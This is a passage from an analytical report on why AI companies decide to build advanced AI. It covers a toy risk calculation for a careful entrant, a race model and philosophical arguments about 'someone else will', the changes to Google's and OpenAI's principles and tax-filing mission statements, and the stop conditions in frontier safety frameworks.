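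OpenAI has never quite claimed an unconditional obligation to build. Elsewhere in the Charter, it qualifies its "must" by saying that it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, once put this more plainly: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this remark against the company. In November 2026, Brockman and Altman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

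Coders could reasonably disagree about how to read the statement in Google's post that the company considers it "an imperative to pursue AI responsibly". This could mean that Google must pursue AI and do so responsibly, or that it must be responsible if it pursues AI. The rest of the sentence is about managing risk at each stage from design to deployment, which favours the second reading.

Askell and colleagues make the most apologetic case for building AI. They believe that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop it with more caution and less commercial pressure. They still accept full responsibility for Anthropic's actions, and they apologise to Claude for any unnecessary harm it may suffer, in case it can be wronged. They would have less to apologise for if they thought Anthropic had a clear duty to build AI.

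Other large developers mostly assume that building will happen. Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* treats superintelligence as already in sight and argues that individuals should have and direct their own. xAI announced in 2023 that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, which is a reason to want AI but hardly an argument that anyone must build it. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman came somewhat closer to discussing whether to build in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he rejected the idea of a race to AGI and asked what kind of AI people want. His answer was still a kind of superintelligence, designed to serve people and stay within limits.

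### The careful developer: a toy calculation

Anthropic relies mostly on the argument that a careful developer should lead, which draws on the argument from inevitability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that it matters who builds AI because the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view, which people sometimes hold, that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

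Suppose he is right. A careful company must still ask whether joining the race makes disaster less likely overall. The following toy calculation is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let:

- *s* be the chance that the new company ends up leading in place of the others;
- *r_o* be the risk of disaster if one of the others leads;
- *r_e* be the risk if the new company (the entrant) leads;
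- *a* be the risk that entry adds by speeding up the race.

Without the entrant, the risk is *r_o*. With it, the risk is *s* × *r_e* + (1 − *s*) × *r_o* + *a*. Subtracting one from the other shows that entry lowers the risk only if

*s*(*r_o* − *r_e*) > *a*

If a company has a 25% chance of leading (*s*), and the risk is 20% when a rival leads (*r_o*) and 10% when the company does (*r_e*), the left side is 2.5 percentage points. The company would then do more harm than good if its entry added three points of risk, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals.

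| Change to the example | Entry lowers risk only if *a* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 points |
| The entrant's chance of leading is 10% | 1 point |
| The entrant's own risk is 15% | 1.25 points |
| The entrant is no safer than the others | 0 (entry can't help) |
| The entrant's example also makes the others 2 points safer | 4 points |

The last row represents what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and copy each other's precautions. This effect adds (1 − *s*) × 2 points, or 1.5 points, to the benefit. In this example, making competitors safer is worth more than half as much as the chance of beating them.

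The result also depends heavily on whether others would build the system anyway. Suppose *a* is zero and entry guarantees that someone builds the system. The risk with the entrant is then 17.5%. The risk without it is 20% multiplied by the chance that the others would build it. If that chance is below 87.5%, staying out is safer, so "probably coming anyway" would not be enough to justify entry on safety grounds. This holds even though the entrant is twice as careful as everyone else and hasn't sped anything up.

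The companies' statements provide some evidence about these terms but put a number on none of them.

The evidence for *s* is about commercial position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considered Anthropic to be winning the AI race. But a small lead may not be worth much. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead to use for extra safety work.

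*Core views* offers a research programme to support the difference between *r_o* and *r_e*, which is evidence of effort. CA23 concedes that Anthropic's models are better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Neither fact is strong evidence about a much more capable system. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His answer was honest, and it is evidence that *r_e* is not small.

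Anthropic has said the most about *a*. In *Core views* it acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As examples of restraint, it said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and that it used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before deploying it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. This is good evidence that Anthropic kept *a* down in 2022, but poor evidence about 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and, by Karpf's account, outcompeting OpenAI.

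The software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak noticed the omission in *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*. He objects that the post never discusses the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom will face strong pressure to accelerate. The post also doesn't explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other companies. Anyone estimating *a* would mostly need information on those two subjects.

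Even if a company lowers the risk by entering, it has shown only that it is better than the alternative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In the example, the careful company still has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster if it leads.

### How a race adds risk

The toy calculation treats *a* as a fixed number. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows where such a number might come from, using a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

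Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the safety level that team chose. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

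The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but if it is too careful, the team in second place can overtake it by taking more risk. When every team knows the others' capabilities, this is worth doing for the second team only if the leader's safety level is higher than the lead divided by *e*. The leader therefore sets its safety level at that value, or at 1 if the lead is large enough.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a new team arrives halfway between the leader and the second team, the lead falls to 0.15, the safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. The new team raises the risk by making the leader hurry, even if it does nothing reckless itself and doesn't win.

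Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team has more reason to cut corners when it can see how close its rival is. Adding teams can increase the danger too, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

The companies' other reasons imply different levels of enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival winning, even safely. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI amounts to a promise of low enmity, as does Brockman's remark that OpenAI's goal isn't to be the builder. In this model, a second-placed team that truly didn't mind losing would put no pressure on the leader. "Democracies should lead" implies high enmity. The worse a company considers a rival's victory, the more risk it will take to prevent it, which could make disaster more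 likely even if the company is right about the rival.

The model has no careful team, because all the teams have the same preferences and differ only in capability. We could add a team that always chooses perfect safety. It would put no pressure on a more capable leader, so it would add nothing to *a*, but it would also hardly ever win, so *s* would be close to zero. To win more often, it would have to be less cautious, which would put pressure on the other teams. Real companies may avoid this trade-off, because careful work sometimes produces a better product. But an entrant that claims both a high *s* and a low *a* needs to explain how it achieves them.

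### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers argued about this kind of reasoning long before AI companies existed. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George opposes chemical and biological weapons, but a laboratory that researches them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

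If we simply count consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this answer ignored the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, and treated a person's deepest commitments as just one more item to be outweighed.

George's case is the most favourable version of the careful developer's argument. There is one vacancy, so if George accepts, he adds no extra chemist (*a* is zero) and certainly displaces the zealot (*s* is 100%). A new AI company adds a competitor while the existing ones stay. George's position is closer to that of a researcher deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic that would otherwise go to someone less careful.

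Jonathan Glover examined the general excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He was reluctant to let people refuse merely to stay blameless if others would suffer for it. But he also showed how easily the excuse fails when many people use it. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each plainly harms somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a person's share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice.

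Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

Parfit's view applies rather well to AI companies. If five of them each build a dangerous system because the other four will, each may be right about the others, but together they have created the inevitability that each cites. His view doesn't imply that any single company should quit, because one withdrawal might achieve nothing or make things worse. It does suggest that the companies are jointly responsible for the outcome and should look for a way to stop together. Askell and colleagues seem to accept part of this when they decline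 to use competition as an excuse for what Anthropic does.

The excuse that a less careful rival would otherwise build the product is weakest when the product does harm by working well. If a supplier refuses to sell a face matcher to the secret police, a sloppier rival might sell them one instead, but that product would be easier to evade, so the careful choice is to refuse.

### Who makes it inevitable

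Amodei attributes the difficulty of restraining AI mainly to money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a passage in which he writes that AI could make trillions of dollars a year and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to impose any restraints on it. Karpf, a scholar who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees about the money but argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

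If he is right, a company that describes the race as a fact of nature could help keep it going by making regulation seem less worth attempting. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei narrows the range of actions people will consider while trying to be helpful. Amodei calls the coming passage inevitable, but in the same essay he warns that believing doom to be inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A belief that nobody can slow down could be self-fulfilling in the same way. It is hard to say how strong that effect might be, though, and investors might have financed the race whatever the executives wrote.

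The companies can fairly reply that they have asked for help in stopping. Quartz (2026) describes a June post in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

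Other critics doubt the motive. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in their own regulation shortly before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk distracted from present harms such as military use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

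Whatever the motives for it, the pause complicates the argument that powerful AI is inevitable, because it shows that a leading company can stop for a while when it chooses to. It doesn't show that every company can stop for long. But Anthropic's bet depended on powerful AI "coming regardless", and the chief executives who now discuss slowing down together run several of the companies that would have to build it.

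Some defenders of Anthropic argue more modestly that someone has to make these decisions and Anthropic at least makes them thoughtfully. Abiri, discussing the constitution, replies that this defence confuses transparency with legitimacy. Anthropic can publish its reasons in full and still have no authority from the people who will live with the results. He notes that in 2023 the company asked about a thousand Americans to help draft principles for a model, and that their version overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. Anthropic had already decided to build the model, so the participants were choosing only how it should behave.

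## Comparing versions: what organisations added and removed

Comparing versions is one of the least subjective ways to study a values statement, because people can usually agree on whether a sentence is still there even if they disagree about what the company meant by it. However, the comparison rarely shows why somebody changed the text.

Researchers need dated copies of each statement. Many come from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which records the date it saved each web page. Researchers then compare two copies line by line, often with the software programmers use to find changes in code. If they have hundreds of texts, they can instead count how often certain words appear each year.

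Even dated copies can be years apart. In its June 2018 post, Google listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. A May 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles* has the same list, followed by a new sentence: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Google could have added this warning at any time between those dates. It removed the list nine months after the date of the second copy.

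### Counting OpenAI's words

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in texts that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025 to measure how often the company wrote about ethics, compared with related subjects such as safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

Their collection has 454 documents: 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications. The team went through 180 publications, found 31 that contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical", and kept the 30 they could reach through OpenAI's site. The 30 are therefore not a representative sample of OpenAI's research. Such words appeared in 17.2% of the publications reviewed (31 of 180) and 3.8% of the website articles (16 of 424).

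Wilfley and colleagues think the difference comes from the audience, since academics expect at least some reference to ethics. That is plausible, and two of the three publications with the most mentions had co-authors from outside OpenAI. But research papers tend to be much longer than news posts, so they are more likely to include any particular word. Some mentions are also incidental. One paper cites a dataset named ETHICS, and the website article with the most mentions announces a new chief compliance officer, who had been Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer at Uber.

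"Safe" and its variants, by contrast, appeared 687 times in the website articles from 2024. The table gives the counts for five words in selected years.

| Word, with its variants | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 386 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 122 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 40 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

These word counts are yearly totals, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more. A company that publishes ten times as many articles will use most words about ten times as often, and OpenAI probably published much more in 2024 than in 2022, before ChatGPT had made it famous. The tenfold rise in "safe" over those two years may therefore be weak evidence of how much OpenAI cared about safety.

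Comparing one word with another avoids this problem. In 2022 OpenAI used "safe" only slightly more often than "alignment", but in 2024 it used "safe" 17 times as often. "Alignment" became rarer while the other words in the table became more common, which a rise in output can't explain. Wilfley and colleagues also found slight supporting evidence in the Wayback Machine. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* originally had the tag "Safety & Alignment" and now has only "Safety".

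The total in the ethics row does not match the team's own reading of the articles. The row adds up to 16 over all the years, which is also the number of articles that use the word. But the team found that eleven of those articles used it once and the other five used it two or three times, which makes at least 21 mentions. The row may count articles, or it may leave out words such as "ethical". The ratio of 687 to 7 may therefore not be exact, though no plausible correction would bring the two figures close.

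Words also change meaning. Most of the 143 uses of "policy" in 2017 are about reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error, in which a "policy" is the rule a program follows to choose its next action. By 2024 the word often referred to governance and compliance. Some uses of "safety" in 2019 are in the name of Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released. Wilfley and colleagues spotted both patterns by looking at the surrounding phrases.

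A company's vocabulary and its commitments can change independently. If the maker of the face matcher replaced "ethical" with "responsible" throughout its principles, a word count would show a large change, even though the company would still be selling to the same police forces. If it deleted "not" from "we will not sell to secret police", the count would hardly change. It might not change at all, because Wilfley and colleagues used a standard English list to remove very common words before counting, and such lists usually include "not".

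Neither OpenAI's 2018 Charter nor its April 2026 principles contains "ethics" or any related word, so both would score zero on a count of such words. Yet in the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer rival, a more demanding commitment than most organisations have made under the heading of ethics.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "increasingly omits" the vocabulary of ethics and that their results show significant ethics washing. The first claim is hard to reconcile with their table, which shows no uses of "ethics" before 2019 and the most in 2024, and OpenAI never used much of this vocabulary in the first place. The second claim depends on treating "safety" as ethical language and on evidence that OpenAI accepted no constraint in return, which a word count can't provide. Their more modest finding, that OpenAI has nearly always preferred to write about safety and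 risk, is sound.

### Google's list of refusals

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Fortune (2018), said the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. In their letter, reproduced in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), employees asked Google to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

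Google decided not to renew the contract and published its principles a few days later, as AP reported. The employees got a published policy, but it was narrower than the one they had asked for. Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or anything else made or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The promise did not mention contractors or use the word "ever", and the employees' term, "warfare technology", covers far more than things whose main purpose is to injure.

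Project Maven, as Google described it, might well have passed this test. The principal purpose of software that flags images for an analyst is not to injure people, even if the military then bombs what the images show. The same post said that Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, says the list led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But TIME reported that Google had bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense, while the list was in force.

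On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives and the list with three broad principles. The table compares the main clauses with the text now on Google's site.

| 2018 text | Text since February 2025 | Decision concerned |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons or technology mainly for injuring people | Removed | Decision to build |
| No surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Removed | Decision to build |
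| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" these | Was the decision to build; now design and how to deploy |
| Where there is a material risk of harm, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Decision to build, and whether to deploy |
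| Four factors for judging likely uses | Removed | Whether to deploy |
| Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | "Feedback mechanisms" | Design |
| Notice, consent and control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" | Design |
| A separate principle on unfair bias | "Avoid unfair bias", as part of a sentence on testing | Design |
| No equivalent | "Advancing the frontier of AI research and innovation" | Building more |

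Google shortened its commitments on design but kept some version of most of them. It removed the outright refusals and replaced them with a weighing of benefits against risks, as the fourth row shows. In 2018, this weighing was a general aim and also a qualification to the first item on the list of refusals, which ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm. The items on weapons and surveillance had no such qualification. The current version applies the weighing to every technology, including weapons and surveillance.

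A supplier of the face matcher that has promised not to sell to secret police, for example, needs to find out who the customer is. If it has instead promised to sell only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, it has to estimate both, and the people making those estimates work for a company that wants the sale.

In the post announcing the revision, Google did not mention the old list and said only that it was updating the principles "to focus on three core tenets". *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) established the removal from screenshots of the earlier page. Unlike some companies, Google left the 2018 post online, with a note at the top directing readers to the new version, so anyone can still check what it promised then.

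### Google's reasons and its critics

Besides arguing that democracies should lead, Google pointed out in the February post that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7 group of rich democracies and the International Organization for Standardization had since published their own frameworks. Common standards are a reasonable ground for shortening a company's list of principles, but a poor one for dropping a refusal unless they contain the same refusal, and Google did not claim that they do. It also said that its product policies and terms of use still prohibit some uses, such as illegal ones.

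Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the post, gave further reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said powerful models were now widely available and largely "commoditized". He also said Western democratic values were under threat, so Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited". He had in mind defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks, and said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

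These reasons do not explain the edit very well. The 2018 principles already told Google to consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available", so it could already take the commoditisation of models into account. Google had also said in 2018 that it would work with the military on cybersecurity, and nothing in the list prohibited the defensive projects Hassabis described. The two reasons are also in tension, since the more commoditised the models are, the fewer things Google is uniquely suited to do.

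In 2018, Google's text on military work covered what the company would refuse and what it would continue to do. By 2025, one of its most senior executives was using the phrase "duty bound" to describe some of this work, although the word "duty" does not appear in the principles.

Google's employees had already answered the point about competitors in the 2018 letter, quoted by Common Dreams (2018), where they wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google". They based this on Google's history and its direct reach into the lives of billions of users, neither of which depends on how many other companies sell similar models.

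Amnesty International's *Google’s shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) called Google's revision a dangerous precedent, and EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) complained of vague language. Senator Markey's office published a letter (2025) asking Google to explain the removal and disclose whether it was developing or had deployed anything that could be considered a weapon.

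Turner makes a more precise criticism in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, where he argues that the removal of the prohibitions contradicts Hassabis's later remark that "nothing's changed about our principles". He is right about that remark. But Hassabis told Axios something slightly different, that "our values and our intent" had not changed, and comparing texts cannot refute a statement about intent. Turner also denies that a promise to weigh benefits against harms is a principle. In his longer essay, he writes that a principle is "something you commit to in advance", which keeps you from finding excuses when the time comes.

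That is a little too strict, because a benefits test with published factors and an independent judge could bind a company quite well. Google's test has neither, since the 2025 revision removed the factors from the principles and Google does the judging. But Turner acknowledges that Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so the company can still refuse work without a list.

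In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work and, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web argues that the 2025 edit removed the standard employees used to challenge such contracts. It is true that they could no longer quote it, but it is less clear whether the old list would have ruled out the deal, since Gemini is a general-purpose model and injuring people is not its principal purpose. Google's lawyers could have made that argument under the 2018 wording, but they would have had to make it to several hundred employees who could cite that wording.

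### OpenAI's Charter and its 2026 principles

Unlike Google, which edited its existing document, OpenAI published a second one and left the first in place. Comparing OpenAI's two documents line by line is less useful because Altman wrote the 2026 text from scratch and hardly any sentences match, so the table compares them by subject.

| Subject | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Altman, April 2026 | Decision concerned |
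|---|---|---|---|
| Rival projects | Stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Expects to need to collaborate with other AGI efforts at times "before proceeding further" | Decision to build |
| Who builds AGI | Mission fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to build it | No equivalent | Decision to build |
| Scale | Must be at the cutting edge of capabilities | Must build huge amounts of infrastructure | Building more |
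| Harmful uses | Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Broad latitude for users, while minimising harm; resist concentration of power | Whether and how to deploy |
| Releases | No equivalent | Release step by step; start cautiously and relax constraints with evidence | How to deploy |
| Safety research | Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and spread it | Make safe systems and continue work on alignment | Design |
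| Loyalty | "Primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"; minimise conflicts of interest | No equivalent | None of these |
| Changes to the text | No equivalent | Be open about when, how and why principles change | None of these |

The first two rows contain the largest losses. In 2018, OpenAI could count it as success if someone else built AGI. The 2026 principles share the Charter's mission sentence but include no circumstance in which OpenAI would step aside. The closest is the sentence about collaborating "before proceeding further", but it doesn't replace the old promise because it is too vague about what would make OpenAI wait.

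The additions are mostly about how to deploy AI. In 2018 OpenAI had few products and wrote about deploying AGI as a distant event that it might influence. By 2026 it was supplying AI to a large part of the world, and the subject of its principles had shifted accordingly. The term "AGI" appears twelve times in the Charter but only twice in the new principles, which are more than twice as long.

Altman gave a reason for this shift in a post on his personal blog, quoted by Euronews (2026). He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This could also be a good reason to drop the promise to assist a rival, because if OpenAI and others stopped competing and helped one leading project to finish, that project would have the ring. The promise makes much less sense if the main fear is a monopoly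 rather than a careless race. Altman does not make this argument about the Charter, however. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggests another explanation, that OpenAI emphasised shared power in response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

The documents do not confirm Euronews's report that OpenAI would "no longer step aside". OpenAI still had the Charter on its website on 24 June 2026, two months after it published the new principles, with no note saying the Charter had been replaced. OpenAI wrote the Charter in the present tense, as the principles "we use", and said the document would be a guide throughout the development of AGI. Altman introduced the 2026 list as "the principles that guide our work" and did not mention the Charter.

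The promise is still public, but its status is unclear. A company does not cancel a commitment by leaving it out of a later text, though repeating this one would have taken only a sentence. The omission is odd in a document that commits the company to openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", because the most obvious thing to explain was whether the 2018 principles still applied.

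Whether the Charter's promise still holds matters partly because OpenAI used to cite it as a safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI has since restructured so that investors can own shares without such a cap, so if the promise has lapsed too, both safeguards are gone.

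### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

US charities describe their mission to the tax authority every year, and the authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. The wording therefore has some legal weight, unlike that of most values statements. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, used version-control software to compare the descriptions that OpenAI's non-profit gave for 2016 to 2024 and found five changes.

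| Tax year | Change | Decision concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped the aims of building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing plans | None of these |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" | None of these |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world build safe AI with an aim to "develop and responsibly deploy" it | Decision to build; how to deploy |
| 2022 | Added that AI should "safely" benefit humanity | Design and deployment |
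| 2024 | Cut everything except a new sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | All three |

Most of the attention has gone to the last change, when OpenAI removed the word "safely". The filings quoted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) include that word only for 2022 and 2023, although all the filings before 2024 mentioned "safe AI technology". Gioino reports incorrectly that "safely" was in every earlier filing. There were six versions of the mission statement and therefore five changes, not the six in the title.

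Gioino quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the deletion. Ebrahim reads it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products, and warns that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it. OpenAI said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

The Charter partly supports OpenAI. Apart from a definition of AGI, the mission sentence in the 2024 filing is the one OpenAI published in the Charter in 2018. OpenAI had therefore used one mission on its website and another on its tax return for six years, and the last edit made the tax return match the website. That edit is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI changed their mind about safety in 2024. Ebrahim's point about accountability still holds, because the tax return gives the mission sentence without the text about safety that accompanies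 it in the Charter.

Two other edits may have mattered more. In 2024 OpenAI also deleted the claim that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every filing but no longer described a company taking billions from investors. In 2021 it stopped describing itself as helping the world to build safe AI and said that it would build general-purpose AI itself. This is the plainest statement of the decision to build in any of the filings, but it came three years after OpenAI announced in the Charter that it would attempt to build AGI directly.

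### What two companies can show

At both companies, the commitments that disappeared or were not repeated were mostly about whether to build something, while those kept or added were mostly about how to design and deploy it. This fits what Greene and colleagues found in 2019, but two companies are too few to show where the whole industry is heading.

Two cases cannot establish that, but they do show that a company can withdraw a prominent promise without explaining why, and that a promise's status can stay unclear for months while both texts are online. They are not enough to tell how often this happens, because Google and OpenAI are among the most closely watched companies in the world, and reporters are far more likely to write about a deleted promise than an added one. Both companies had also made unusual promises. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance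 applications* notes that the 2018 pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. A company that never promised to refuse weapons work has no such promise to delete, and may look more consistent for that reason.

Revisions do not all change statements in the same way. The Toronto Declaration became firmer in revision, and some companies have moved specific commitments into frontier safety frameworks, which are also revised.

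No published study seems to compare successive versions of values statements across many companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's series comes closest, but it mainly tracks how many companies have principles and would miss a company that kept its principles but deleted the refusals. Wilfley and colleagues call for research across the wider industry, by type of company and by country.

Such a study would be fairly cheap. Researchers could fix a list of companies in advance, retrieve an archived copy of each company's principles for the same date every year, and code each prohibited-use clause and stop condition as new, unchanged, weaker, stronger or gone. Fixing the list first would keep them from choosing the companies that had already been in the news. They would also need to search other documents before recording a clause as gone. A company may, for example, have moved its ban on selling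 face-matching software to secret police from its principles to its terms of use, where the ban might be easier to enforce.

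## Reviews of safety frameworks: written conditions for stopping

AI companies that say little in their principles about holding a system back often say more in their frontier safety frameworks. These documents address whether to release a model and, in some cases, whether to continue training it, so they are the most likely place to find a condition for stopping.

The frameworks apply only to enormous harms, however. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism that could kill more than a hundred people or do over a billion dollars of damage. A company could sell face-matching software to a secret police force without coming near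 either threshold, so a framework is no substitute for a prohibited-use clause like the ones Google deleted.

### From a threshold to a stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, is a fairly typical example. It works in four steps.

1. OpenAI picks a type of danger, such as cyberattacks, and describes two levels of ability. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of risk with no precedent.
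2. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. It can add slower checks, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from it. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results.
3. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.
4. If the safeguards for a High model are inadequate, OpenAI does not release it. If OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model needs, it must "halt further development" until it has.

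The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and a committee of the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

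The case shows a weakness in the fourth step. OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified in 2025, so a reader then could not have worked out from the framework what OpenAI would need to have in place before it continued. OpenAI had a decent excuse, since it is hard to specify defences against a model that nobody has built yet. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies those safeguards, so the company sets the standard for continuing when it already wants to continue, and possibly in a hurry.

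### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have signed since. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in France. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

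This stop condition is firmer than anything in Google's or OpenAI's principles, because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue. But the commitments are voluntary and the companies set the thresholds, so a company can set them high enough that it never has to stop.

Some signatories have set no thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The other 12 had published frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026.

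### How many frameworks contain a stop condition

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. METR came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge of their value, but it quotes the clauses it counts, and anyone can check them.

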